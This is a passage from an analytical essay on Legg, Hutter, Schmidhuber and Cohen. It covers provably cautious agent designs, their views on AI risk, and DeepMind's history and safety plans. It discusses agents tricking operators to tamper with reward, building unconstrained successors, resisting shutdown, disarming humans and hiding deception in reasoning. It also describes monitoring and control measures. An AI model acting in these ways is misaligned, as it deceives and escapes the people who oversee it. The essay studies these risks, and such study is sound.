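where γ is the discount factor and *w* is the starting weight of the true environment. With *L* at 999, γ at 0.99 and a true environment whose program is 100 bits long, the limit is about 6.9 million steps, however long the agent runs. Because of the logarithm, a 200-bit program only doubles it.

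The random handovers get rarer but longer. On the schedule used in the proof, with the same discount factor, mentors would be in control roughly 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion. The agent eventually works mostly on its own, but a human mentor could have to wait a long time for that.

The safety theorem covers any catastrophe that a program can recognise. If *L* is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent will never cause the catastrophe before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 result, this doesn't depend on the weight of the truth. But each extra bit in the program doubles both the required *L* and the limit on deferrals. For a 100-bit program, which is very short for a description of any real disaster, *L* has to be around 10³⁰ even if we ignore a constant factor in the theorem, and the limit on deferrals is about 10³⁴ steps. The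 agent might defer far less often, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. The design may keep it from achieving things that are beyond all its mentors. Mentors may also have to take over in situations they would never have got into themselves. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

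### Ambition that ends at the door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put their agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any steps left in it earn zero. The agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. By the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, that episode's rewards are already fixed, so power outside the room cannot increase them.

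In some episodes a human mentor chooses the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results. These episodes are more likely when the agent expects to learn a lot from them, and become rare as it runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expected it to do far better than a human mentor, because people miss much of what they could learn from their observations.

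But like the agent in the recycling plant, this one can't tell from past rewards exactly where they come from. If it thinks its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes this number.

Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses for the memory they need to predict events during an episode. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory. If each extra memory cell halves a hypothesis's starting weight, a hypothesis that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. With a strong enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

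This proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth. The evidence for this is thin. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard for simple games, those built for larger environments used more memory. The result also applies only in the long run, and in 2021 Cohen and colleagues still had only informal arguments about what the agent would do before then. One is that an agent can be dangerous only if it has a well-informed plan for the outside world, but it will be harmless if it simply believes that its rewards stop at the door.

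Even an agent with no outside ambitions can give bad advice. It earns reward by convincing the operator, and being correct helps only if the operator can recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, because people could find the errors and try again, for example by asking the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. That seems too optimistic, because if the operator leaves with a convincing but faulty design for a new virus or a power grid, the harm could be irreversible even though the agent never aimed to cause it.

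### From ideal agents to neural networks

Unlike Q-learning, the ideal agents don't run on ordinary computers, so developers would have to approximate them, probably with trained neural networks. It isn't clear how much of each guarantee would still hold.

The effect of negative rewards looks fairly easy to reproduce. A typical predictive network's probabilities add up to 100%, so none goes missing, but designers could add an explicit death state with zero reward. Martin and colleagues proved that this leads an agent to the same choices. Leike and colleagues already used mild negative rewards when they deducted a point per step to encourage agents to finish sooner. It is much harder to know at what level of ability a machine would discover how to destroy itself.

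The proof for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. A neural network uses the same internal settings for many situations, so an interruption in one could affect what it learns about others. The sealed room is easier to keep when the agent is a network, since developers can stop counting reward when an episode ends. But this doesn't ensure that the trained network's goals will be limited to that episode. The memory penalty would also need an equivalent in a network.

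The pessimistic designs seem the most fragile, because their safety depends on the agent never dismissing an unlikely warning about something that has never happened. Training data contains no examples of it, so ordinary training does little to determine what probability a network assigns to the warning.

A simpler form of human guidance has partly worked. Everitt and colleagues report that a standard deep-learning agent makes around a million fatal mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a second network on human examples to block dangerous actions. This network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings but only some in more complex ones.

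Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful about building pessimism into neural networks. They cite research suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, developers might be able to adapt existing methods to build Golden Handcuffs. Ebtekar and Cohen also mention a 2025 paper in which Xu and colleagues show how to train networks to be pessimistic, though for a different purpose. In another 2025 paper, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell describe an agent that maximises reward while staying close to a human demonstrator's behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed to find out whether any value of *L* makes their agent both safe and useful enough for real tasks, and theory is needed to predict whether good results will hold outside the experiments.

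## What Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber say about the danger

Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber all expect machines to surpass humans, but they disagree about how much there is to fear. Legg has called AI the greatest risk of this century. Hutter expects people to lose control of it eventually, and writes about this calmly. Schmidhuber thinks advanced machines will mostly take no interest in humans.

### Legg's case for preparing early

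In the last chapter of his 2008 thesis, Legg asked whether superintelligent machines were possible and whether building them was a good idea. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a machine, and not the best one possible.
2. Several routes to machine intelligence might work, and it isn't obvious that they will all fail.
3. If one of them works, the effect on humanity will be immense.
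4. Ethical and social thinking develops more slowly than technology.
5. People should therefore start preparing while the chance still looks small, because once it looks large they will have too little time.

To support the first premise, Legg compared the brain with 2008 hardware. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire a few hundred times a second at most. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner, carried signals 4 million times faster and worked at 20 million times the frequency. Legg dismissed the idea that brains have a mysterious extra ingredient as a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on a force outside physics.

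These figures show that components better than the brain's exist, but not that anyone knows how to make them intelligent. Legg accepted that we might not be able to design such a machine. The premise is hard to dispute, though, because machines now outperform the best humans at many mental tasks.

He described three routes in some detail. The first was to scale down AIXI, though no attempt had come close to its power.

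The second was to simulate a brain. Legg pointed out that researchers wouldn't have to understand the whole brain, only copy its basic units and connect them correctly. He was encouraged that the neocortex, which handles language, planning and perception, has much the same layered structure throughout and may use a single learning method. When scientists swapped the signals going to the visual and auditory areas of a newborn ferret's brain, each area learned to process what it received. A crude estimate put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times that of the fastest computer in 2008. If that estimate was a hundred times too low, Legg expected a powerful enough computer in about ten years.

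The third route was artificial evolution. Natural evolution selects for intelligence only where it helps to produce offspring. Legg thought a program that selected for intelligence directly, perhaps using a practical version of his own measure of intelligence, should make much faster progress. He suggested that volunteers might donate computing time, as they had already donated more than two million years of it to the search for extraterrestrial life.

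Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which was not one of these three routes. Legg had included neural networks in a list of other techniques that might suddenly advance, but his premise didn't require him to predict which technique would succeed. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a lack of computing power could have held up all three.

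On the third premise, Legg argued that humans dominate the Earth through intelligence, not strength or speed, so a machine far more intelligent than humans would have something close to absolute power. He thought it could bring unprecedented prosperity or a nightmare, because "power amplifies intention". He was certain that people would build a much more powerful machine soon after the first convincingly intelligent one. He was overconfident about this, but the premise requires only a very capable machine, not an intelligence explosion.

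As evidence that ethics lags behind technology, he cited the centuries of debate over gender and racial equality, which many parts of the world still haven't accepted. One exception came in 1974, when biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species before anyone was known to have been harmed. They agreed on safety rules the next year. But they were a small group with fairly similar interests, so rival companies and governments will probably find it harder to agree.

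Legg didn't give enough support for the step from a small probability to a duty to prepare. If enormous stakes were enough, someone could demand that we stop all radio broadcasts in case hostile aliens are listening. Preparation also has to be useful, affordable and difficult to postpone. Suppose there is a 5% chance of superintelligent machines within 30 years, and that starting work now would cut the risk of catastrophe, if they arrive, from 20% to 15%. The work would then lower the overall risk by 0.25 percentage points, or one chance in 400, which would easily justify paying a few hundred researchers. But if the work made no difference, it would have no benefit however high the stakes, and if it drew attention to the technology and started a race, it could do more harm than good.

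If good answers take 20 years to find and clear warning signs appear only 10 years ahead, anyone who waits for the signs will have half the time they need. Legg's argument is therefore good support for his modest conclusion that people should think seriously about these machines. It doesn't establish what they should do, and stronger measures, such as stopping research, would need a separate argument.

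### Legg's forecasts

In 2011 Legg answered a questionnaire about the risks of AI. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

He was also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The question assumed badly done AI, so his answer isn't an estimate of the overall risk. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would probably do it efficiently.

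Some of his other answers make the case for early preparation look weaker. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem in making AI safe before anyone knew how it would work, and expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" until researchers understood AGI more concretely. But he had warned in his thesis that waiting until the machines seemed near would leave too little time for debate. If he was right both times, people may have only a short period in which to prepare usefully. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he also worried that once mainstream researchers took it seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

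In a blog post on 31 December 2011, Legg kept his earlier forecast, a log-normal distribution (a curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, it gives a 10% chance by about 2021 and a 90% chance by about 2036. His questionnaire answers from the same year gave a much wider range, so the exact percentages probably don't deserve much weight.

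He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022, though it couldn't process sound.

In a 2023 interview, Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He repeated the figure in December 2025 for what he called minimal AGI, a system that can do the mental tasks we typically expect of people.

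By keeping his estimate at 50% for so long, Legg has in effect become more confident, unless minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011. A smooth curve through his questionnaire answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance before 2028. Once 2025 had passed without AGI, only 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points fell before 2028, so his estimate should have dropped to about one in six.

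In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, so it doesn't show whether his estimate had changed.

His latest published view is shared with Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter. They wrote in 2026 that the possibility of passing AGI and reaching superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". They think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or move fairly smoothly beyond it to a weak form of superintelligence.

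### Hutter on losing control

Hutter's forecast in his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* is bleaker than most of Legg's, though its tone is more relaxed. He wrote that people could give the first advanced machines many different goals, "but ultimately we will lose control", as machines build further machines. Those machines would compete for limited computing resources. The ones with the goal of acquiring more resources would tend to get them and spread, until nearly all the survivors had that goal. They would avoid hostility only where it wasn't to their advantage, just as countries have largely replaced war with economic competition because modern war usually does both sides too much harm.

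A small advantage is enough to produce this result. Suppose one machine in a thousand concentrates on gathering resources and adds 10% to its holdings each round, while the rest add 5%. If they all start with the same amount, the gatherers own half of everything after about 150 rounds and 99% after about 250.

The result is less certain for machines that plan ahead. A machine that wants to help people can gather resources just as hard as its rivals and spend them on people later. If it gives away 1% of its holdings each round, an otherwise identical rival that gives nothing away will have twice as much after 69 rounds, but it needn't fall behind if it saves its gifts for later. Competition therefore favours machines that wait to help people as well as those that keep everything for themselves. That may not help anyone living during the competition, since even well-meaning machines would have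 a reason to delay helping them.

Hutter said this kind of competition might not arise if there were only one machine from the start, or if a powerful world government suppressed it, probably with a great loss of privacy and freedom. He thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was that people would lack the will to continue, but he didn't think even this was very likely. He compared the difficulty of resisting technology and market forces to that of acting on climate change. He suggested that humanity might already be like a spaceship near a black hole, able to escape in principle but without the engine power to do it.

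Hutter's calm may come partly from the questions he left open. He said he was describing plausible futures, not desirable ones, and that what is desirable is subjective. He wondered whether any value was universal and suggested one candidate, the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. He believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, so intelligent machines could meet that standard after humans were gone. But he raised this value only as a possibility, and he didn't say he would be content with such an outcome.

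### An economy without jobs

In 2012 Hutter predicted that governments would stop paying his salary when a digital version of him could do the same research for almost nothing. In 2026 he published what he calls his first generally accessible book, about what would happen if the same happened to everyone.

Hutter's *Job-Less Utopia* starts from the premise that AGI and advanced robots will eventually make economic output permanently independent of human labour, according to a critical blog review that quotes it. Governments could then tax the much larger output and pay everyone a basic income. Hutter thinks the usual case for patents and copyright weakens when AI can invent and write at almost no cost, and he proposes shorter patents and compulsory licences to limit the concentration of wealth. The bookseller's description, copied in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the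 Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, adds a "bullshit tax" to discourage jobs that exist only to keep people employed. It also presents the "crisis of meaning" in a world without work as a temporary product of culture.

Hutter used the AI model Claude as an editor, and the reviewer complains that nearly every sentence reads as if a machine wrote it. But Hutter says he critically reviewed and approved all the text, so it seems fair to treat the arguments as his.

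The political part of the plan is harder than the economic part. Workers can now pressure governments and employers by striking, but when nobody needs their labour, Hutter writes, "a strike is merely self-imposed privation". He expects functioning democracies to correct themselves, because the people who lose their jobs will become a voting majority. The threat of revolt might also restrain rulers, though he admits that autonomous weapons would weaken that threat.

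The reviewer doubts that people who are economically useless, disarmed and under constant surveillance would keep any power, regardless of their constitution. One of Hutter's examples is that the United States financed itself mainly through tariffs for its first 150 years without democracy collapsing. The reviewer replies that the taxed trade still depended on human work. That seems right, so the example is poor evidence about a country that no longer needs its workers.

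Hutter's 2012 argument is a further problem for the book's plan, because a state that supports millions of idle citizens has to compete with states that spend the money on more machines. Nobody will be able to tax the machines if people lose control of them altogether, so the plan works only if that loss of control never happens or comes much later than mass unemployment.

### Schmidhuber on machines with better things to do

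Schmidhuber has argued for years that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, with whom they can compete or cooperate. Children, for example, care mostly about other children, and politicians about other politicians. He therefore expects very intelligent machines to care mainly about one another and pay little attention to humans, much as humans pay little attention to ants. People haven't tried to exterminate all ants, and a great many still exist.

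In a 2017 essay for Scientific American, he added that most of the advanced machines would leave Earth. Space is hostile to people but suits robots, and it contains far more energy and material than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. He expected some machines to remain fascinated by life, at least until they fully understood it. The rest would spread through the solar system and then the galaxy.

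Schmidhuber is also unworried about the near future. In an interview with the Guardian in May 2023, he said that about 95% of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. He thought nobody could stop the research, because countries have different goals, and he was more worried about nuclear bombs than about current AI. He pointed out that people can use the same tools against those who misuse them. But we can't infer much about the worst results of a field from what most of its researchers intend. Physics led to nuclear bombs even though only a small part of it was ever about bombs.

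His critics reply that indifference can also kill, as when a builder who doesn't hate ants pours concrete over their nest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that an AI with no feelings about people could still have a use for their atoms. Hutter's outward explosion supports the critics, because he expected that humans would have to flee the spreading computers until the expansion became too fast to escape.

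The size of space doesn't remove the danger. The machines would start out on Earth, so they would probably use its power stations, metals and factories before they could reach the asteroids. They could also leave the Earth dark and frozen by collecting most of the Sun's light before it reached the planet.

Such machines would give up very little by sparing the Earth, but if they had no interest in us, they would have no reason to give up even that. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and noted that a man with that fortune won't give someone $77 just because they ask. People sometimes give up a much larger share of what they have to protect wildlife, but they do it because they care at least a little. So Schmidhuber's reassurance depends more on the machines keeping some interest in us than on their lacking it.

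### What they disagree about

The three men differ first over whether people can choose the machines' goals. Legg wanted humans to define them. Hutter thinks the initial choice of goals matters less once competition starts. Schmidhuber has worked since the early 1990s on artificial curiosity, which rewards a system for finding things it can learn from. He expects advanced machines to set many of their own goals.

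Schmidhuber's Gödel machine supports Legg's side, because it shows that a machine could in principle rewrite itself completely and still serve its original purpose. Hutter's argument is harder to answer, since competition can change which machines hold power even if no machine changes its goal. If he is right, making one machine safe will achieve little unless somebody also limits competition.

They also differ over whether humans would be in the way. The comparison with ants leaves out that people, unlike ants, could switch off an AI or build a rival to it, at least at first. So even a machine with no use for our atoms could have a reason to disarm us. This danger is greatest early on, when machines are strong enough to act but people can still stop them, whereas Schmidhuber mostly describes a much later time.

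No theorem can settle whether it would be a loss if machines succeeded us, because that is a question of values. Schmidhuber has encouraged people to see humanity as a small step in the universe's progress towards greater complexity, and to be content with that role. Legg treated extinction as a catastrophe to avoid, and Hutter left the question open. Even someone who shares Schmidhuber's view has reason to care about the machines' goals, because a reward maximiser that spent the rest of time keeping its reward signal at the maximum would be a disappointing successor.

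### The goals of a superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence's final goals to be hard to predict, but think some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. These include gathering energy and computing hardware, working faster, and avoiding shutdown. Most machines with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to seek resources even without the competition Hutter describes.

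The report also contains a version of his argument about competition, applied to countries. Countries that adopt technologies which increase their power tend to survive and expand, whatever those technologies do to human welfare.

Genewein and colleagues discuss knowledge-seeking as an alternative to maximising reward. They suggest that a machine that seeks knowledge would avoid irreversible changes and favour cooperation, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. This gives some support to Schmidhuber's hope that curious machines would preserve life, although their experiments would still use up energy and material.

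They warn that even a system that only answers questions could have an incentive to influence the world. If its aim is to predict accurately, it can do better by making the future more predictable, for example by steering its users towards questions with easy answers. They also expect economic pressure to push developers away from such limited systems, because human supervision is slow and expensive.

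Genewein and colleagues call resistance to shutdown a technical problem "with known theoretical solutions", and cite Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents and a 2015 paper on corrigibility. This is too generous, because Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning requires an agent that can recover from every mistake, and the 2015 paper concluded that none of the proposals it examined met all its requirements. Genewein and colleagues do add that these results are largely theoretical, and that turning them into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge.

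The rest of their report is about how AI's abilities might grow, so they assume that researchers will make it safe enough, though they stress that this is "by no means a given". They add that safety problems could slow progress, because developers can't make good use of machines they can't control. This would offer some protection if developers noticed the problems in time, but Cohen's argument about tampering suggests the worst ones might come without warning.

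## Legg's path from Lugano to DeepMind

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, two years after finishing his thesis, to build the kind of machine he had warned about in the thesis. Google has owned the company since 2014, and Legg is still its chief AGI scientist. Several other universal AI theorists followed him there, including Hutter.

### From Auckland to London

Legg took his first degree at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, then wrote a master's thesis, *Solomonoff Induction* (March 1997), at the University of Auckland under the mathematician Cristian Calude. Solomonoff induction is the prediction half of AIXI, so Legg already knew that half three years before Hutter published the definition.

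Legg then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. One was Webmind, a New York start-up that Ben Goertzel had founded to build a thinking machine. It ran out of money in 2001. In 2003 Legg went back to academia to start his doctorate at IDSIA.

After his doctorate, Legg stayed in Lugano for a while as a finance researcher, working on models of cognitive bias. His thesis had won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, a California group that worried about superintelligent machines. He then moved to the Gatsby Unit at University College London, which studies how brains compute and learn. He met Demis Hassabis there in 2009. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience.

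On 31 October that year, Legg gave a free public talk for the UK Transhumanist Association. The outline began with Solomonoff induction, moved through AIXI and MC-AIXI to what the brain could teach people who build AI, and ended with whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

### How AGI got its name

Legg also suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" during these years. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he says that Goertzel wanted to write a book about the old dream of AI, a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. Most AI at the time did one thing, such as playing poker or reading text aloud, and Legg suggested adding the word "general" to the name. The book, a collection that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out under that title in 2007.

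Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in industrial or military work, and Legg says this is close to what he means now. The term spread through Goertzel and Legg, however, not through Gubrud.

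Legg meant AGI as the name of a research field, but people online soon began using it for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. That use required a definition, and Legg now thinks he may have made a mistake by not supplying one. When he talks to people whose forecasts differ from his by a decade, he often finds that they expect the same events but use the word differently.

Legg's own definition of AGI has two stages. Minimal AGI matches what people can typically do, while full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, he would give a system thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known. If it passed them all, a team allowed to inspect its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task it failed, and a single failure would disqualify it.

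The new test is stricter in one way than the universal intelligence score he devised with Hutter, because nothing can make up for a failure. The earlier score is an average, so brilliance in some environments can offset incompetence in others.

### Founding and funding

Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family who had worked for charities and on public policy. Suleyman has recalled that they already promised to build AGI safely and ethically in their business plan from the summer of 2010. Most investors did not believe in AGI, so this was an odd promise to make to them.

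Much of what outsiders know about DeepMind's founding comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis whose publisher advertises "unprecedented access". That access is a reason to trust the book's details, but perhaps also to expect some sympathy for the founders.

In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran and the investor Peter Thiel supported. Journalists favor the story that Hassabis caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. According to *Book Review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

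In an interview summarised in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby says that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel usually gets the credit for the investment too, but Mallaby says his part was to encourage his partners to make unpopular bets. These accounts don't really conflict, since one is about an introduction and the other about a decision. If both are right, the story gives too much weight to the chess and too little to Legg's contacts.

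Some of the other early investors were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was already giving money to research on its dangers. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

By late 2012 Thiel had lost interest. *Book review*, another review of the biography, posted on the forum LessWrong, says his reasons were cost and that AI had become too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense if Thiel was watching other investors. That autumn a neural network from Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in December Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid for the small company that the network's inventors had set up.

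DeepMind could not match that kind of money for long. Hassabis wasn't keen on joining Google, according to the same review, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising. The founders sold the company in January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

### What came over from the theory

DeepMind and universal AI shared a basic picture of an agent that learns from reward and does well in many different environments. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, was already an established field beyond Lugano, but the emphasis on generality is easier to trace to Legg. In 2011 he said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding between them.

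DeepMind started with old Atari video games, which Joel Veness, the lead author of MC-AIXI, had helped to turn into a standard test for general agents. In 2013 it trained a neural network to play seven of them from the pixels on the screen. The network beat earlier programs on six games and a human expert on three. In 2015 a paper in *Nature*, with Legg and Veness among its authors, extended this to 49 games. The program was given the picture, the score and the list of possible actions, but not the rules. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days.

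To compare games with very different scoring systems, the researchers set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the program 401.2, so the program's result was

```
(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7)  =  1,327%
```

In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points, the program scored 0%. The average of its scores on the two games is over 660%, which looks superhuman despite the zero. Instead of averaging, the researchers counted the games on which the program reached at least 75% of the tester's level, and found 29.

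This resembles a small version of the Legg–Hutter measure, with 49 environments instead of infinitely many and equal weights instead of weights based on complexity. It also has the measure's main problem, because somebody chose the games, and the same program would have looked much worse on a list with more games like Montezuma's Revenge.

The Atari program's agent used Q-learning, which needs no model of the game, instead of comparing possible futures as AIXI does. It explored mostly by making random moves, so it never found the long sequence of moves that earns the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge. It also learned each game from scratch, so it met only the first half of Legg's 2011 condition.

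DeepMind came closer to AIXI's form in 2019 with MuZero, which learned its own model of Atari games, chess and Go and used it to search ahead. MC-AIXI had combined a learned model with a similar kind of search ten years earlier. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on games, co-authored the papers on both systems. MuZero's advance over MC-AIXI was mainly due to its neural network, which came from a different research tradition.

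### Colleagues from Lugano and Canberra

IDSIA was also strong in that tradition. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, who wrote the 2013 Atari paper with five others, had been Schmidhuber's doctoral students and worked on neural networks rather than universal AI. Most of the theorists arrived later. Except for Hutter's, the dates in the table come from early papers that list the person at DeepMind, so some may have joined sooner.

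| Researcher | Earlier connection | At DeepMind by |
|---|---|---|
| Daan Wierstra | Doctorate at IDSIA | 2013 |
| Alex Graves | Doctorate at IDSIA | 2013 |
| David Silver | Co-author of MC-AIXI | 2013 |
| Joel Veness | Lead author of MC-AIXI | 2015 |
| Laurent Orseau | The delusion box, with Ring | 2016 |
| Jan Leike | Hutter's student in Canberra | 2017 |
| Tor Lattimore | Hutter's student in Canberra | 2018 |
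| Tom Everitt | Hutter's student in Canberra | 2019 |
| Marcus Hutter | Legg's supervisor | 2019 |

Hutter gives his position at his former student's company as senior staff researcher.

Some of the others have left DeepMind. Leike went to OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment work. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Graves went to NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano that Schmidhuber had co-founded. Silver left in early 2026 to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Suleyman, the third founder, is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, where he works on the company's own models.

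### The ethics board and what replaced it

When the founders sold DeepMind in 2014, they required Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine *1843* described a confidential agreement under which that board, not Google, would control any AGI that DeepMind built. If the description is right, Google made a very unusual concession for a buyer, although it may have thought at the time that it was giving up very little.

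Google never published the names of the board's members. By most accounts it met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI as a rival. DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused. The military condition has also weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

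Only bodies inside the company remained. Legg had built up a technical safety team by 2016, and it produced the work on interruptible agents and the gridworld tests. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis named Legg as one of five people who would choose a scientific board to oversee research. Legg also leads an AGI Safety Council, which studies extreme risks and recommends precautions, whereas the ethics board was supposed to have control.

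The fullest statement of the company's plans is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages from April 2025. Rohin Shah is the lead author, and Legg and Everitt are among the others. The paper divides the dangers into four kinds: people misusing AI, AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, honest mistakes, and harm from many people and systems interacting with no single one at fault. It concentrates on the first two and proposes two defences against unintended aims. Developers try to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case the training has failed, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an employee who might be disloyal.

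Almost nothing in this plan comes from theorems about AIXI. It includes no negative reward that makes a too-capable machine shut itself down, and no proof that a machine will be cautious about events that have never happened. The plan assumes that AI will go on looking roughly as it does now and that its abilities won't jump suddenly, so researchers would have time to adjust their methods. This fits Legg's view, held since at least 2011, that safety work needs a concrete machine to work on. Because it assumes gradual progress, the plan protects least against the abrupt kind of failure that Cohen and Hutter describe.

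In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing full details of its safety testing.

### Late 2026

The founders' hold on DeepMind has weakened further this year. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) called this a profound change at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google described his new role as expanded, with more time for science and long-term strategy. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), however, three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.

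Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. The team doesn't seem to be the technical safety group, because Shah and Anca Dragan, who lead that work, were still at DeepMind in September.

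Legg has taken on a more public role. In September he, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI for a general audience. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, notes that Legg is both a director and the managing editor. The launch essay lists loss of control over self-improving systems as a concern. The essays carry a disclaimer that they are not Google's official view, so the institute gives Legg a platform but no power over what Google releases.

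In one of the first essays, Shah and Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable. Today's best models work through problems partly in ordinary language, so people can check that text for signs of deception. According to a Chinese report on the launch, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), the essay criticises OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in this transparency. Shah and Dragan think that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help.

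### Building what he feared

In 2011, a few months after founding DeepMind to build AI, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century.

Legg had given his answer a few years earlier, around the time he finished his thesis, in comments on Yudkowsky's blog posts. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to find an extremely robust way of making AI friendly to humans before building a powerful machine. Legg thought this was risky for two reasons. People who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important. Solving the problem first would also take longer than building the first AGI, so a small group with a harder task than everyone else and fewer permitted methods was unlikely to build AGI first.

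So Legg aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter. He told Yudkowsky that provably safe designs would be no use to people who were already dead. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought that worrying about the safety of AGI was "nuts". He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety. In 2011 he said he expected the team that built the first human-level machine, not the machine itself, to scale it beyond human level, which gave him another reason to care who built it first.

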